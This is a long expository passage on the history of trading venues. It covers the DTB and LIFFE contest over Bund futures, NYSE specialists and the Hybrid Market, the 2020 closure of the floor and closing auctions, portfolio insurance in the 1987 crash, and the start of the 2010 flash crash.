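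In a working draft, Cantillon and Yin tested the access explanation with monthly membership records for 518 trading groups through the 1990s. In their model, each group joins London, Frankfurt, both or neither, depending on fees, liquidity, the cost of joining and whatever else it values about an exchange. They then reran the model, changing one condition at a time. Without the deregulation of access, DTB would have had only slightly fewer members. Without its admission fee of up to DM 102,000, it would have reached half of all memberships at least a year and a half sooner. The simulation understates the effect of deregulation because it ignores how fewer members would have meant less trading, which would have reduced membership further. But the effect would have to be much larger to matter much.

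Better liquidity didn't explain the pattern either. Traders valued it, but they also wanted different things from an exchange, such as particular products, and those differences had much more influence on which one they joined. A firm could also reach either market's liquidity through a broker without becoming a member. DTB grew mainly by recruiting firms new to both exchanges, which made up 245 of its 331 new members. Changes in the law were a minor reason they joined.

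Many firms belonged to both exchanges, and in Cantillon and Yin's model this helped London more than Frankfurt. The result surprised them, because dual membership let a firm try Frankfurt without giving up London. In the model, DTB would have reached half of all memberships almost four years earlier if firms had been forced to choose. The study explains who joined but does not try to explain why trading shifted to Frankfurt when it did. Pirrong's account of depth and fees is better evidence on the timing, as is the role of the German banks, whose orders kept DTB's screen-based market going long enough for its lower costs to matter.

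### The contracts that still needed a floor

LIFFE had nearly lost the Bund, but it defended pit trading for its other big business, futures on short-term interest rates. A spokesperson quoted in *Liffe still losing ground to rival* (Verity, 1998) said that the Bund was a simpler contract and that there was currently "no electronic trading platform that can replicate the trading of these products". Trading in the short-term interest rate futures was up 58% so far that year, which seemed to support this view.

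The claim may well have been true in May 1998. Traders in short-term rates often buy one delivery month and sell another as a single deal, which was hard to do on the screens of the time. But LIFFE acted as if this limitation was temporary. In July it dropped plans for a new trading floor costing about £250 million and chose to develop an electronic system for about £25 million. It moved its financial contracts to screens in 1999. In 2004 it was using an electronic short-term interest rate contract to try to take business from Chicago's Eurodollar pit.

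### Ordinary days only

By the mid-1990s, a careful reader of the early studies could have known that a screen was about as good as a pit for trading Bunds in normal conditions, but not how it would behave in a crash. The volatile periods in the Bank of England paper were only busy stretches within eight weeks of 1995. Each market was also a backup for the other while both were open. If quotes in Frankfurt thinned out, traders there could turn to London, and people trading between the two would pull the prices back together.

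By the autumn of 1998 that backup was gone. Russia had defaulted on its debt in August, and in September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. By Pirrong's figures, Frankfurt's average spread in September and October was only slightly wider than in July, even though October had about three times as many trades. This is only mildly reassuring, because many investors that autumn were rushing to buy German government bonds, not to sell them, and an average over 129,000 trades in a month would not reveal ten minutes in which nobody was bidding.

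## New York: a floor kept alongside the machines

London's futures exchange gave up its floor soon after it lost the Bund. The New York Stock Exchange tried instead to keep people and machines in one market, with a person ready to take over when automatic trading went wrong. It has used some version of this arrangement since 2006. In 2020 it had to trade without its floor for about nine weeks, which gave economists a chance to measure what the people on the floor contributed.

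### What specialists did with their discretion

Specialists had to quote when nobody else would and stand aside when customers could trade with each other, but these duties left much to their judgment. Keith and Grody list four roles in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* that one person might play within a minute: broker for orders others had left at the post, dealer with the firm's own money, auctioneer, and matchmaker for brokers who needed the other side of a trade. In the 1980s specialists acted as dealers in less than 20% of the shares traded, so most of their influence came from running the auction and knowing who wanted to buy or sell what.

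*Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), a study based on years of visits to the floor, describes how specialists used this influence. A former specialist acted out what he did when several brokers turned up at once, each with 200,000 shares to sell. He told everyone to calm down, then bid $20 for just 100 shares. If somebody sold him those, he bid $19 for the next 100 and asked whether they wanted to go on. With the price falling a dollar per hundred shares, the brokers had good reason to wait while he looked for buyers.

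Specialists also gave "looks", partial hints about the orders waiting in the book. In 2003 Beunza and Millo watched a broker describe a large buy order to a specialist before handing it over. The specialist said the stock was "a little heavy", meaning that many others were already trying to buy and the broker might do better to come back later. Looks mattered most for very large orders, which a broker had to hide from most of the market but reveal to someone to find a counterparty. A specialist whom both sides trusted could tell each of them enough to trade without exposing the order to everyone else.

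The specialist could also profit from the same knowledge. Suppose one customer will sell at $20.00 and another will buy at $20.02. The specialist should let them trade with each other, but could instead buy from the seller, sell to the buyer a moment later, and keep two cents a share, a practice called interpositioning. In 2003 the SEC accused specialists of interpositioning and of front-running, which is trading ahead of a customer's order. That October the exchange fined five of its seven specialist firms $150 million for "habitual abuse" of their position. According to Beunza and Millo, the firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle, and in 2006 a judge reversed the conviction of leading specialists.

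The SEC also accused specialists of freezing the software that matched small orders. Specialists told Beunza and Millo that they did this because they could not hold an auction while the price kept moving. That may often have been true, but a freeze looks the same from outside whether the specialist is gathering buyers or getting their own trade in first, which makes this kind of discretion very hard to audit.

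### Why the exchange automated

Critics had long wanted to close the floor. In *A Failure of Communication*, Nowak (1993) counted 17 human contacts in a single trade under the old manual system. Five were needed to get the buyer's order to the floor and execute it, and twelve to bring in the seller's order and report back to both sides. He thought a computer network could do any legitimate part of this work. William Donaldson, the exchange's chairman, had taken the opposite view on television the year before, saying, "We don't think a machine can do that for you."

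The exchange's technical staff could not simply overrule the people whose work they wanted to automate. Keith and Grody point out that these people were often wealthy and independent, and that some sat on the exchange's board.

The floor's position weakened in 2003, when the exchange's chairman, Richard Grasso, resigned amid an outcry over his $190 million pay and retirement package. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules that linked US share exchanges and directed orders to whichever one had the best price. The plan at first exempted the New York exchange because its auctions were slow, but Lawrence Harris, the SEC's chief economist, argued successfully that this would give specialists an unfair advantage. He told Beunza and Millo that, apart from some difficulties with revealing orders, trading "would just be a database problem". To take part, New York would have to respond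 to an incoming order within a second, but an auction at a specialist's post could take 30.

Fast matching software had been around for years by then. New York adopted it for most of its trading because a regulator left it little choice.

### The Hybrid Market, step by step

The exchange introduced its Hybrid Market at the end of 2006. An order to buy at the market price went through these steps:

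1. The matching engine filled the order immediately from the order book. Previously the exchange had offered this only for small orders, and customers had to request it with a special code. Hybrid removed the size limit and made automatic trading the default.
2. The engine kept filling the order until the price reached the edge of a range fixed for that stock. The exchange called this edge a Liquidity Replenishment Point.
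3. If the price went past that point, automatic trading in the stock stopped. The specialist collected orders at the post, looked for people willing to take the other side, perhaps put in some of the firm's own money, and held an auction.
4. Automatic trading started again.

In the opening example, most of the sellers had cancelled their orders, and a customer buying 3,000 shares paid as much as $23.00 a share. Suppose the same order arrives under Hybrid, and the range for that stock ends at $20.50. The engine fills 1,000 shares at $20.02 and 500 at $20.10, then stops. The specialist then has time to ask whether anyone will sell the other 1,500 at, say, $20.15, and some of the sellers who cancelled may come back once they see that there is no news.

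This slower mode was rare. Just after the launch, automatic trading was available about 99% of the time. Around 2010, prices hit the limits about 50 times on a normal day across the whole exchange.

Specialists also kept the opening and closing auctions, because the one-second rule applied only between 9:30 and 4:00. These auctions supplied as much as 70% of their income and gave them daily practice at the job they would have to do in an emergency.

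Under Hybrid, specialists were supposed to hold auctions by hand while the engine traded the same stock, and they couldn't keep up. "The order walks away from you," one of them told Beunza and Millo. The engine was also slow, taking 360 milliseconds to process an order when rivals took about ten. The exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from a peak of 83% in 2003 to 27% in 2009, although much of that business went to cheaper electronic markets that would have threatened it anyway. By early 2008 the exchange had closed three of its five trading rooms.

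In November 2008 the exchange stopped making people compete with the engine, under a redesign by a team that included current and former floor traders. Specialists became "designated market makers". They gave up their advance view of incoming orders and in return got their own trading algorithms and new subsidies. They still had a duty to quote, but a reduced one. They now held auctions by hand only at the open, at the close, in special situations and when a price hit its limit. The exchange's market share stopped falling but did not recover.

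Beunza and Millo call this design "blended automation". The exchange keeps both an automated and a manual way of doing the same job, and uses the manual one only in exceptional conditions and in daily auctions, which keep people in practice. They compare it to an airliner with an autopilot and a pilot. Their main evidence is that the exchange did not have to cancel a single floor trade after the crash of 6 May 2010, while its all-electronic rivals cancelled thousands.

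They are less sure that the design can last. A few minutes of auctions a day may keep an experienced trader sharp but not be enough to train a new one. The human contact they had seen in 2003 had also mostly gone from the trading day. In 2009 they stood with a market maker for an hour while he watched six screens, and no broker came by.

### What speed did to ordinary trading costs

The effect of automation on the spread depended on which part of the trading process the exchange sped up. Until early 2003, specialists updated the best displayed bid and offer by hand. Software then began updating them whenever the order book changed. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used the software's gradual introduction to compare stocks that already had it with stocks still waiting for it. Quicker quotes especially help programs that are feeding large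 orders into the market, and algorithmic trading increased. Spreads narrowed, most clearly in the shares of large companies.

Hybrid had the opposite effect. It cut the time needed to execute a market order from ten seconds to less than one, and *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (2011) found that spreads widened. Hendershott and Moulton attribute this to adverse selection, the risk that the person who wants to trade with you knows something you don't. Say a market maker is offering shares at $20.02 when news makes them worth $20.10. If an order takes ten seconds and passes through a specialist, the market maker has time to change the price. If it takes less than a second, a faster trader will often buy first, so market makers charge everyone a wider spread to cover such losses.

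Hendershott and Moulton also concluded that Hybrid made prices less noisy, with fewer moves that soon reversed. An earlier draft, *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, reported that such moves had increased. Both versions report higher trading costs, so that finding seems more reliable than their findings about noise.

The 2003 and 2006 results are probably compatible. The automatic quotes of 2003 gave everyone fresher information, including the people posting quotes, while a specialist still handled many of the trades. Hybrid, in 2006, made it easier to trade against a price before the person who posted it could change it.

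Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured the cost of this kind of race in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message from a period in 2015. Ordinary market data show only who won a race, but this record also shows who lost, because it includes attempts to trade or cancel that arrived too late. Each large stock had about one race a minute. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth about half of the smallest possible price change, but races made up about a fifth of all trading volume.

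They estimated that racing costs investors about half a basis point, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, which comes to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. A market design that prevented races would make trading about 17% cheaper by their measure of the cost of liquidity.

That cost has to be weighed against what fast traders provide. Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) found that more high-speed activity on Nasdaq meant more shares on offer in the order book and smaller short-term price swings. They concluded that such activity need not hurt long-term investors. Most evidence from normal trading is consistent with the view that trading got cheaper for ordinary customers, and could have got somewhat cheaper still if the fastest firms had not been racing each other.

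### The floor closes, 23 March 2020

By early 2020 about 80% of the exchange's volume was electronic, and the number of floor brokers had fallen from about 2,000 to a few hundred. On 23 March the exchange closed the floor after two people there tested positive for COVID-19. Earlier closures, such as the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had stopped all trading, but this time electronic trading continued.

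The effect of the closure was hard to isolate because share prices had just had one of their fastest falls ever and spreads were wide everywhere. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) therefore compared New York's stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. If the average spread rose from 10 to 16 cents in New York and from 10 to 15 cents on Nasdaq over the same weeks, this method, called difference-in-differences, would attribute five cents of New York's increase to the pandemic and one cent to the closure.

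They found that spreads widened on New York's stocks relative to Nasdaq's, and that pricing errors grew. A pricing error is roughly how far trade prices are from an estimate of what the stock is worth. Manne (2023), in *Not so fast, robots*, an article from Roesch's university, puts the increase at 2 to 6%. That effect is modest, but surprising for a few hundred people in a market that was already mostly automatic.

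The closure removed only some of the human judgment. Designated market makers kept working from other locations, but floor brokers could not execute trades at all, and everyone lost face-to-face contact.

The floor reopened in stages, which helped to separate those losses. On 26 May a reduced number of brokers came back, with masks and plexiglass barriers, while market makers still worked remotely. Some market makers followed in June. If the only thing missing had been the brokers' ability to send orders, their return in May should have fixed the problem. Brogaard and colleagues compared the two reopenings and concluded that people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack. Roesch gave Manne another reason, which is that clients let brokers use some discretion over an order and get better results.

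This sounds a lot like the "looks" of 2003. But if brokers had mostly stopped visiting market makers during the day, as Beunza and Millo saw in 2009, the useful talk probably happened among brokers or around the auctions.

The comparison with Nasdaq has a weakness. Nasdaq lists many technology companies, while more of New York's companies depended on supply chains that the pandemic had disrupted. If investors became more uncertain about New York's companies in particular after 23 March, New York's spreads would have widened more than Nasdaq's even if the floor had stayed open.

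The exchange did its own study, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) describes. It compared the month before the closure with the period from 23 March to 15 April and found that spreads widened and that fewer orders were available to trade against in the last half hour of the day. Share prices had crashed in the first period and were recovering in the second, so one might have expected spreads to narrow. But the study, as described, had no comparison group, and the exchange had an interest in keeping its floor. The Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reports the exchange's claim that floor traders save investors millions of dollars a day.

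According to the same article, the closure caused no significant drop in market share, which suggests that customers did not consider the floor essential. *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, by the securities industry association SIFMA, does find a decline that was at least temporary, but another exchange group also lost business in those months.

### The last ten minutes of the day

Research on the closing auction challenges the floor most directly. At 4:00 the exchange pairs all the closing orders in a stock at a single price. Funds use this price to value trillions of dollars of holdings, and index funds need to trade at it. By 2018 closing auctions accounted for about a tenth of US share trading.

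At the time, ordinary customers had to send their closing orders to New York by 3:50, with narrow exceptions. Floor brokers could also use D-Orders (short for "discretionary"), which they could enter, change or cancel until ten seconds before 4:00. The exchange published running estimates of the closing price and volume from 3:45, but left D-Orders out until 3:55. From 3:50 to 3:55, everyone without a broker on the floor therefore saw an estimate that omitted about a third of the auction.

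Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, compared the closing auctions of large companies listed on New York and Nasdaq from 2011 to 2018.

| Measure | New York | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimated closing price just before 3:55 | More than 105 basis points | 10 basis points |
| Share of final auction volume already matched by then | 58% | 98% |
| Part of the auction's price change that reversed by the next morning | 66% | 27% |

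On a $100 share, an error of 105 basis points is $1.05. In about one in six New York auctions, adding the D-Orders at 3:55 turned a surplus of buyers into a surplus of sellers, or the reverse. The overnight reversals matter more than the estimates because they suggest the final price itself was wrong more often in New York.

When the floor closed, D-Orders disappeared. The share of volume matched by 3:55 rose from 56% to 84%, then fell to 55% when the brokers returned. While the floor was closed, the price estimates also improved by more than 100 basis points relative to Nasdaq's. The pandemic is an unlikely explanation for a change that began when the floor closed and reversed when it reopened.

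Some of that improvement is close to automatic, though, because an early estimate will be closer to the final result if nobody can send late orders. The 2020 draft had much weaker evidence about the final price. During the closure, closing prices moved further from the last trades before the auction, and the change in overnight reversals was too small to distinguish from chance. The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* (2025) makes a stronger claim, attributing New York's larger reversals to unusual last-minute imbalances, particularly in stocks where high broker fees may discourage competition. It treats the closure as evidence that the link is causal.

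The Congressional Research Service reviewed the early research and found it mixed. Supposing that the floor helped during the day and did harm at the close only partly reconciles the studies, because Roesch lists auction quality among the things that got worse without the floor. The problem may lie in the auction rules. Brown's *The Quote Not Taken*, which also used the 2020 closure, found that differences in auction design accounted for much of the mispricing at the open.

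### Who benefited from the people who stayed

People who traded New York's stocks during the day probably got slightly better prices because of the floor. Clients with large or awkward orders had more to gain, since they could pay a broker to wait, ask around and decide. In a sudden price move, the slower mode could in principle protect anyone who had sent an order without a price limit, including small investors who didn't know what a specialist was.

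Much of what brokers sold at the close was the right to act after other people had to stop, which is valuable even to a broker with no judgment. Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Orders earned the exchange between $52 million and $101 million in fees in 2018. The cost fell on investors who relied on the closing price without using a floor broker. Hu and Murphy also suggest that the brokers' privileges may partly subsidise firms that have a duty to quote during the day, in which case investors at the close were helping to pay for steadier prices earlier in the day.

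Software has since taken over more of the brokers' work. Lichoulas (2025), a data scientist at the exchange, reports in *NYSE Closing Auction* that all floor brokers have used outside software that automates D-Order entry since 29 August 2025. In September 2025, D-Orders made up about 60% of volume leading into the close. As brokers adopted the software, the share of D-Orders arriving in the last ten seconds before the deadline rose from 4.45% to 13.4% in just over a year.

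On 31 July 2026 the exchange narrowed the privilege. PRIA's *NYSE Smooths Out Auction Imbalances with Quick Rule Tweaks* (2026), a summary of the official notice, reports that the exchange now counts D-Orders in its published imbalance figures from ten minutes before the close. Hu and Murphy had suggested a similar change six years earlier. Brokers can no longer cancel or change a D-Order in the final minute, but they can still send a new one until ten seconds before the close.

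## October 1987: many funds following one selling rule

The New York Stock Exchange kept people on its floor after 2006 partly so that they could take over when prices moved too fast. In October 1987 people still handled nearly all the trading, at the specialists' posts in New York and in the Chicago pit for futures on the S&P 500 share index. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash.

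Several of the biggest sellers that Monday were following a formula called portfolio insurance. The pension funds that used it had handed over the decision about how much to sell when prices fell.

### Imitating an option

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a set price until a set date. A fund that owns shares and a put on them can still gain if prices rise, and the most it can lose is the drop to the set price plus what it paid for the put. In the 1980s a big fund could not buy long-dated puts on the whole market in the size it needed. But Fischer Black, who had earlier argued for a fully automated exchange, had published a theory of option prices with Myron Scholes in 1973. The theory implied that a fund could get nearly the same result as a put by selling some shares each time the price fell and buying some back each time it rose.

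Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at Berkeley, turned this into a product. Their firm was the only one in the business in 1982, but within a few years most big investment banks offered a version. Bookstaber (2017) recalls in *This Is the End* that he ran programs for Chrysler, Ford and Gillette. Carlson (2007) writes in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that most insurers left the clients' shares alone and sold index futures against them, which was cheaper. They ran their models from time to time and then traded in batches.

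For a fund that hedges with futures, and ignoring interest and dividends, the rule is:

h = 1 − N(d), where d = ln(S/K) / (σ√T) + σ√T / 2

Here h is the fraction of the shares to hedge, S is the index level, K is the level the fund wants to protect, T is the time left in years and σ is the expected volatility. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. When S falls, d falls and h rises, so the fund has to sell more futures.

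A hypothetical fund owns $100 million of shares when the index is at 100. Its managers want to protect a level of 95 for a year and expect volatility of 15%. The index declines shown below happen within a few days, so T stays at one year.

| Index | d | Fraction hedged | New futures sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.417 | 34% | |
| 95 | 0.075 | 47% | $12.5 million |
| 90 | −0.285 | 61% | $12.8 million |

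A 5% fall means selling $12.5 million of futures, and a 10% fall means selling about $25 million in all. The typical program of the time was similar. It called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, which investigated the crash for President Reagan.

Over the year the protection would cost this fund about $3.7 million, because the fund keeps selling after falls and buying back after rises. That calculation assumes the fund can trade at every price on the way down. If the index drops straight from 100 to 90, the fund has to sell at 90 what it meant to sell at 95, and loses roughly another $0.7 million.

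### When one fund's sale is the next fund's signal

A single fund had little reason to worry about its own effect on prices. *The Operation of Futures Markets* notes that small and medium-sized trades in these futures tended not to move the market. The rule becomes a problem when many funds use it, because each fund's sales lower the price that the others put into the formula.

Some simple algebra illustrates this. Suppose bad news lowers prices by s%, and every 1% fall makes insured funds sell enough to push prices down by a further g%. The total fall F consists of the original shock plus the part that the selling adds, so F = s + gF. Rearranging gives:

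F = s / (1 − g)

A 3% shock becomes a 6% fall if g is 0.5 and a 15% fall if g is 0.8. If g is 1 or more, each round of selling is at least as big as the one before, and the total has no limit.

In this sketch, g depends on how much money follows the rule and how far a given sale moves the price. The assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987. If the market's depth stayed the same, a fourfold increase would raise g from 0.2 to 0.8 and the fall after a 3% shock from 3.75% to 15%, even though no fund had changed its formula. In a real market g would vary, falling when bargain hunters arrived and rising when dealers ran out of money.

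When Rubinstein and Leland, the inventors of portfolio insurance, first discussed the idea in 1976, one of them asked, "Gee, what happens if everybody wants to do this?" Rubinstein recalled the question in a roundtable that Derivatives Strategy published as *Portfolio Insurance Revisited* (2000). The two men expected markets to become more volatile, which Rubinstein didn't think was necessarily bad, but they did not expect a crash. On 12 October 1987, a week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported critics' fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

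### From Wednesday to Monday

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, after poor trade figures and news of a bill in Congress to end tax breaks for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares were under portfolio insurance, so under the formulas portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend an adviser told one client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

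Other traders could work out that this backlog existed. Some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply once the insurers had finished. A few mutual funds also had to raise cash, because their customers were asking for their money back. On Monday, by the Brady Commission's account, events went roughly like this:

- 9:30 a.m.: Sell orders swamp the New York floor, and many specialists do not open their stocks for up to an hour. The futures pit opens on time, with prices falling.
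- 11:00: Stocks begin a rally that lasts less than an hour.
- 11:40 to 2:00 p.m.: Insurers sell about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares. The Dow falls from 2,140 to 1,950, partly on reports that the exchange might close.
- 2:45: The Dow is back at 2,000.
- 4:00: It closes at 1,738.

One institution sold 13 batches of shares worth just under $100 million each, then stopped at about two o'clock.

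Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of the nearly $21 billion of shares traded in New York. In Chicago, insurers sold 34,500 futures contracts, equivalent to about $4 billion of shares. The commission calculated that this was over 40% of futures volume, excluding trades by the locals. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which uses the futures regulator's data on large traders, gives a share of 12 to 24%. The two figures are compatible because the 34,500 contracts were about 21% of the 162,000 traded that day when the locals' trades are included. The insurers' sales were a small fraction of what their formulas called for.

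### The link between Chicago and New York

Arbitrageurs normally kept prices in the pit and on the stock exchange close together, as they later did with the pit and Globex. When futures were cheaper than the shares in the index, they bought futures and sold the shares. So when pension funds sold futures in Chicago, arbitrageurs soon passed the selling on to shares in New York.

Arbitrageurs used the New York exchange's SuperDOT system to sell hundreds of different shares at once. On Monday it received orders for 396 million shares, and the mechanical printers at some posts could not keep up. Arbitrageurs who did not know when their shares would sell could not know whether a trade would make money, and after about two o'clock many of them gave up.

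This removed some of the selling in New York, but it also removed buyers from the pit. Futures fell as much as 20 index points below the shares. Many insurers were allowed to sell only futures, so they kept selling at that discount, while many investors who might have wanted cheap futures weren't allowed to buy them. The futures price also seemed to point to a further fall, which anyone thinking of buying shares could see. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

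On Tuesday the New York exchange barred brokers from using SuperDOT for index arbitrage on their own account. Between 10:00 and 12:15 futures fell 27%, which implied a Dow of about 1,400 when the actual index was around 1,700. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then suspended trading, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour.

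The commission blamed the broken link for much of the damage. Tuesday's suspension fits a slightly different reading, that shares did better when the pit was fully closed than when it still published prices but had lost its arbitrageurs. One 45-minute episode on such a day is weak evidence for either reading. The commission recommended coordinated trading halts, and exchanges later adopted circuit breakers.

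### How people performed

Specialists had a duty to buy when nobody else would, and at first many of them did. On Monday, they bought as a group just under $486 million more stock than they sold, most heavily in the first hour and a half. But their total buying power that morning was at most about $3 billion.

The specialists' behaviour also varied a great deal. In a sample of 50 large stocks, 30% of the specialists were net sellers on Monday and 82% were on Tuesday. The Brady Commission also examined detailed records for 31 stocks and judged whether each specialist had traded against the market's movement or added to it.

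| | Leaned against it | Added to it | Took little part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 19 October | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Tuesday 20 October | 39% | 39% | 22% |

Some had spent their money, but the commission concluded that a lack of money did not explain what others did. It thought it understandable that they would not throw away capital in what looked like a hopeless cause. That is fair, but it means the duty was weakest when customers most needed it.

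Some specialists also misjudged opening prices. On Monday, two large stocks opened down 17% and 19%, then recovered about four-fifths of the loss within an hour. Customers who sold at the opening got a terrible price because one person had guessed wrong under pressure.

On NASDAQ, where dealers had no duty to keep the market orderly, some dealers stopped answering their telephones. The commission could not establish how many, and others who wanted to trade had more calls than they could take. Many dealers reportedly would buy or sell only 100 shares at the price they quoted. Of the 50 largest firms, 18 stayed out of the automatic system for small orders on Tuesday. That system also shut itself off in any stock where dealers' quotes no longer made sense, and it was unavailable for the top 50 stocks for an average of 43% of Monday and 53% of Tuesday.

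Small investors often couldn't reach their brokers. Those who did might wait more than an hour to learn whether an order had gone through. These delays mattered because prices were moving so fast that the Dow fell 11.2% in the last hour of Monday alone.

In Chicago the crash tested Melamed's argument that locals would buy when no other customer wanted to. Until about 2:30, they bought as prices fell. By the end of the day they had bought $221 million more than they sold, about 1% of the volume and far too little to replace the missing arbitrageurs.

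People outside the trading floors did the most to contain the damage. Futures traders who lost money on Monday had to pay the clearing house before it paid the winners, which left even firms with offsetting positions short of cash. Two firms waited until after three o'clock on Tuesday to receive $1.5 billion, and rumours spread that the clearing house had failed. Banks had begun to worry about lending to securities firms. Before the markets opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply money to the financial system, and its New York officials telephoned the big banks. Carlson cites a newspaper report that Citicorp's lending to securities firms, normally between $200 million and $400 million, then jumped to $1.4 billion. That afternoon many companies announced that they would buy back their own shares, and prices finally began to rise.

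### The argument over the cause

The cascade theory, which holds that feedback between prices and portfolio insurers' sales caused the crash, became perhaps the most widely held explanation, according to the Boston Federal Reserve's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993). Officials disagreed about it from the start. The SEC concluded that futures-based strategies had significantly accelerated and worsened the fall but were not its only cause. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange said after its own inquiry that portfolio insurance was one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the futures regulator said the trading records did not match the cascade theory at all.

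Leland and Rubinstein defended portfolio insurance, their invention, by pointing out that insurers sold only 0.2% of the value of the US stock market on 19 October. They questioned whether selling one share in every 500 could lower prices by 20%. Rubinstein added in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988) that insurance accounted for perhaps 12% of the change in net sold positions that day.

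Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that the comparison with the market's total value is misleading because a bet's effect depends on how fast the market can absorb it. They estimate that events in the stock market as a whole happen about 225 times faster than in a typical individual stock. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of a stock's daily volume every day for 225 days. Using price effects measured on about 400,000 orders in individual stocks from 2001 to 2005, they calculate that the insurers' sales should have lowered prices by about 17%, compared with the actual fall of 32% over those days.

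That would make portfolio insurance responsible for about half of the crash, but the estimate is rough. The same method predicts a 46% fall for 1929, when the market fell 25%. Kyle had also worked for the Brady Commission. Still, Leland and Rubinstein's 0.2% is a weak defence, because nobody on the floor that day had the time or money to treat $6 billion of sales as small.

Evidence from abroad is harder to explain with the cascade theory. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national markets and found that 19 fell more than 20% that month. The US had the fifth-smallest fall, measured in local currencies. Markets with computer-directed trading, which includes portfolio insurance, fell less on average than markets without it. Several Asian markets also fell on 19 October before New York opened.

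Roll's comparison shows that a market could crash without portfolio insurance. It is weaker evidence on whether portfolio insurance made the American crash worse, because the countries' results were not independent of each other. Asian investors had just watched New York fall for three days, with portfolio insurers among the main sellers. Roll also found that each market's usual response to world movements explained its fall far better than any of its trading rules did. That finding doesn't explain why the world's markets fell together, and the US was a very large part of the world market.

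People can also follow a selling rule without a computer. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, surveyed investors just after the crash. Only 5.5% of institutions said they used portfolio insurance, but 10.2% had some policy of selling to stop a loss, as did 10.1% of wealthy individuals. About half of the institutions had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before the crash. Shiller suspected that portfolio insurance was partly a fashionable name for selling that nervous investors would have done anyway.

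Leland also pointed out that the market had crashed in 1929 without portfolio insurance. Bruce Jacobs, a fund manager and longtime critic of the strategy, replied in an interview with Derivatives Strategy (2000) that in 1929 people had bought shares with borrowed money and lenders forced them to sell as prices fell. Both are probably right, which counts against blaming either computers or the formula alone. In 1929 people did the trading, under a different rule that also made investors sell because prices had fallen.

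Leland later helped explain how modest sales could do so much harm. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* describes a model he published with Gerard Gennotte in 1990. In the model, if insured funds hold just 5% of the market and nobody knows they are there, their selling can set off a 30% fall, because other investors assume the sellers have bad news and won't buy. An insurer selling by formula was only reacting to the price, but a buyer in New York had no way to tell.

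This suggests that insurers should have announced their sales in advance. Rubinstein's firm considered publishing its orders in the Wall Street Journal, but feared that people would blame the announcement for the next fall. When it tried to give a couple of hours' notice of a trade, it found that this was against the rules. Notice might have brought in buyers who needed time to decide, but it might also have helped the traders who were already selling ahead of the insurers.

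By Rubinstein's account, most insured funds did not fall below their promised minimum in the crash, though many did worse than expected. The formula assumed that trading was cheap and that prices moved without jumps, which was reasonable for one $100 million fund on an ordinary day. But on 19 October, the funds using it had a backlog of at least $8 billion to sell, and the specialists had at most $3 billion to buy with.

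## May 2010: the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company decided how much to sell and left only the pace to a program, whereas the insured funds of 1987 had let a formula decide the amount. That afternoon the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and briefly erased $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Soon after three o'clock, most prices were back near their earlier levels.

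The flash crash began in the E-Mini, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronically traded S&P 500 future. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, spent almost five months reconstructing the day. They released a preliminary version of their joint findings in May and the full version on 30 September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists both.

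### Thirteen minutes in the E-Mini

Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the value of buy orders waiting in the E-Mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 the fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. The regulators did not name the company, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed. The company could have hired a broker to judge the pace or entered the orders by hand, but it chose an execution algorithm that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

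In the previous twelve months, the same company had once sold at least as many contracts in a single day. That time it combined manual trading with several algorithms that used price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

At first the market coped. High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and some longer-term investors bought futures. Arbitrageurs also bought futures, and sold either SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, or the shares in the index. By 2:41 the high-frequency traders together had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, which was a lot for them.

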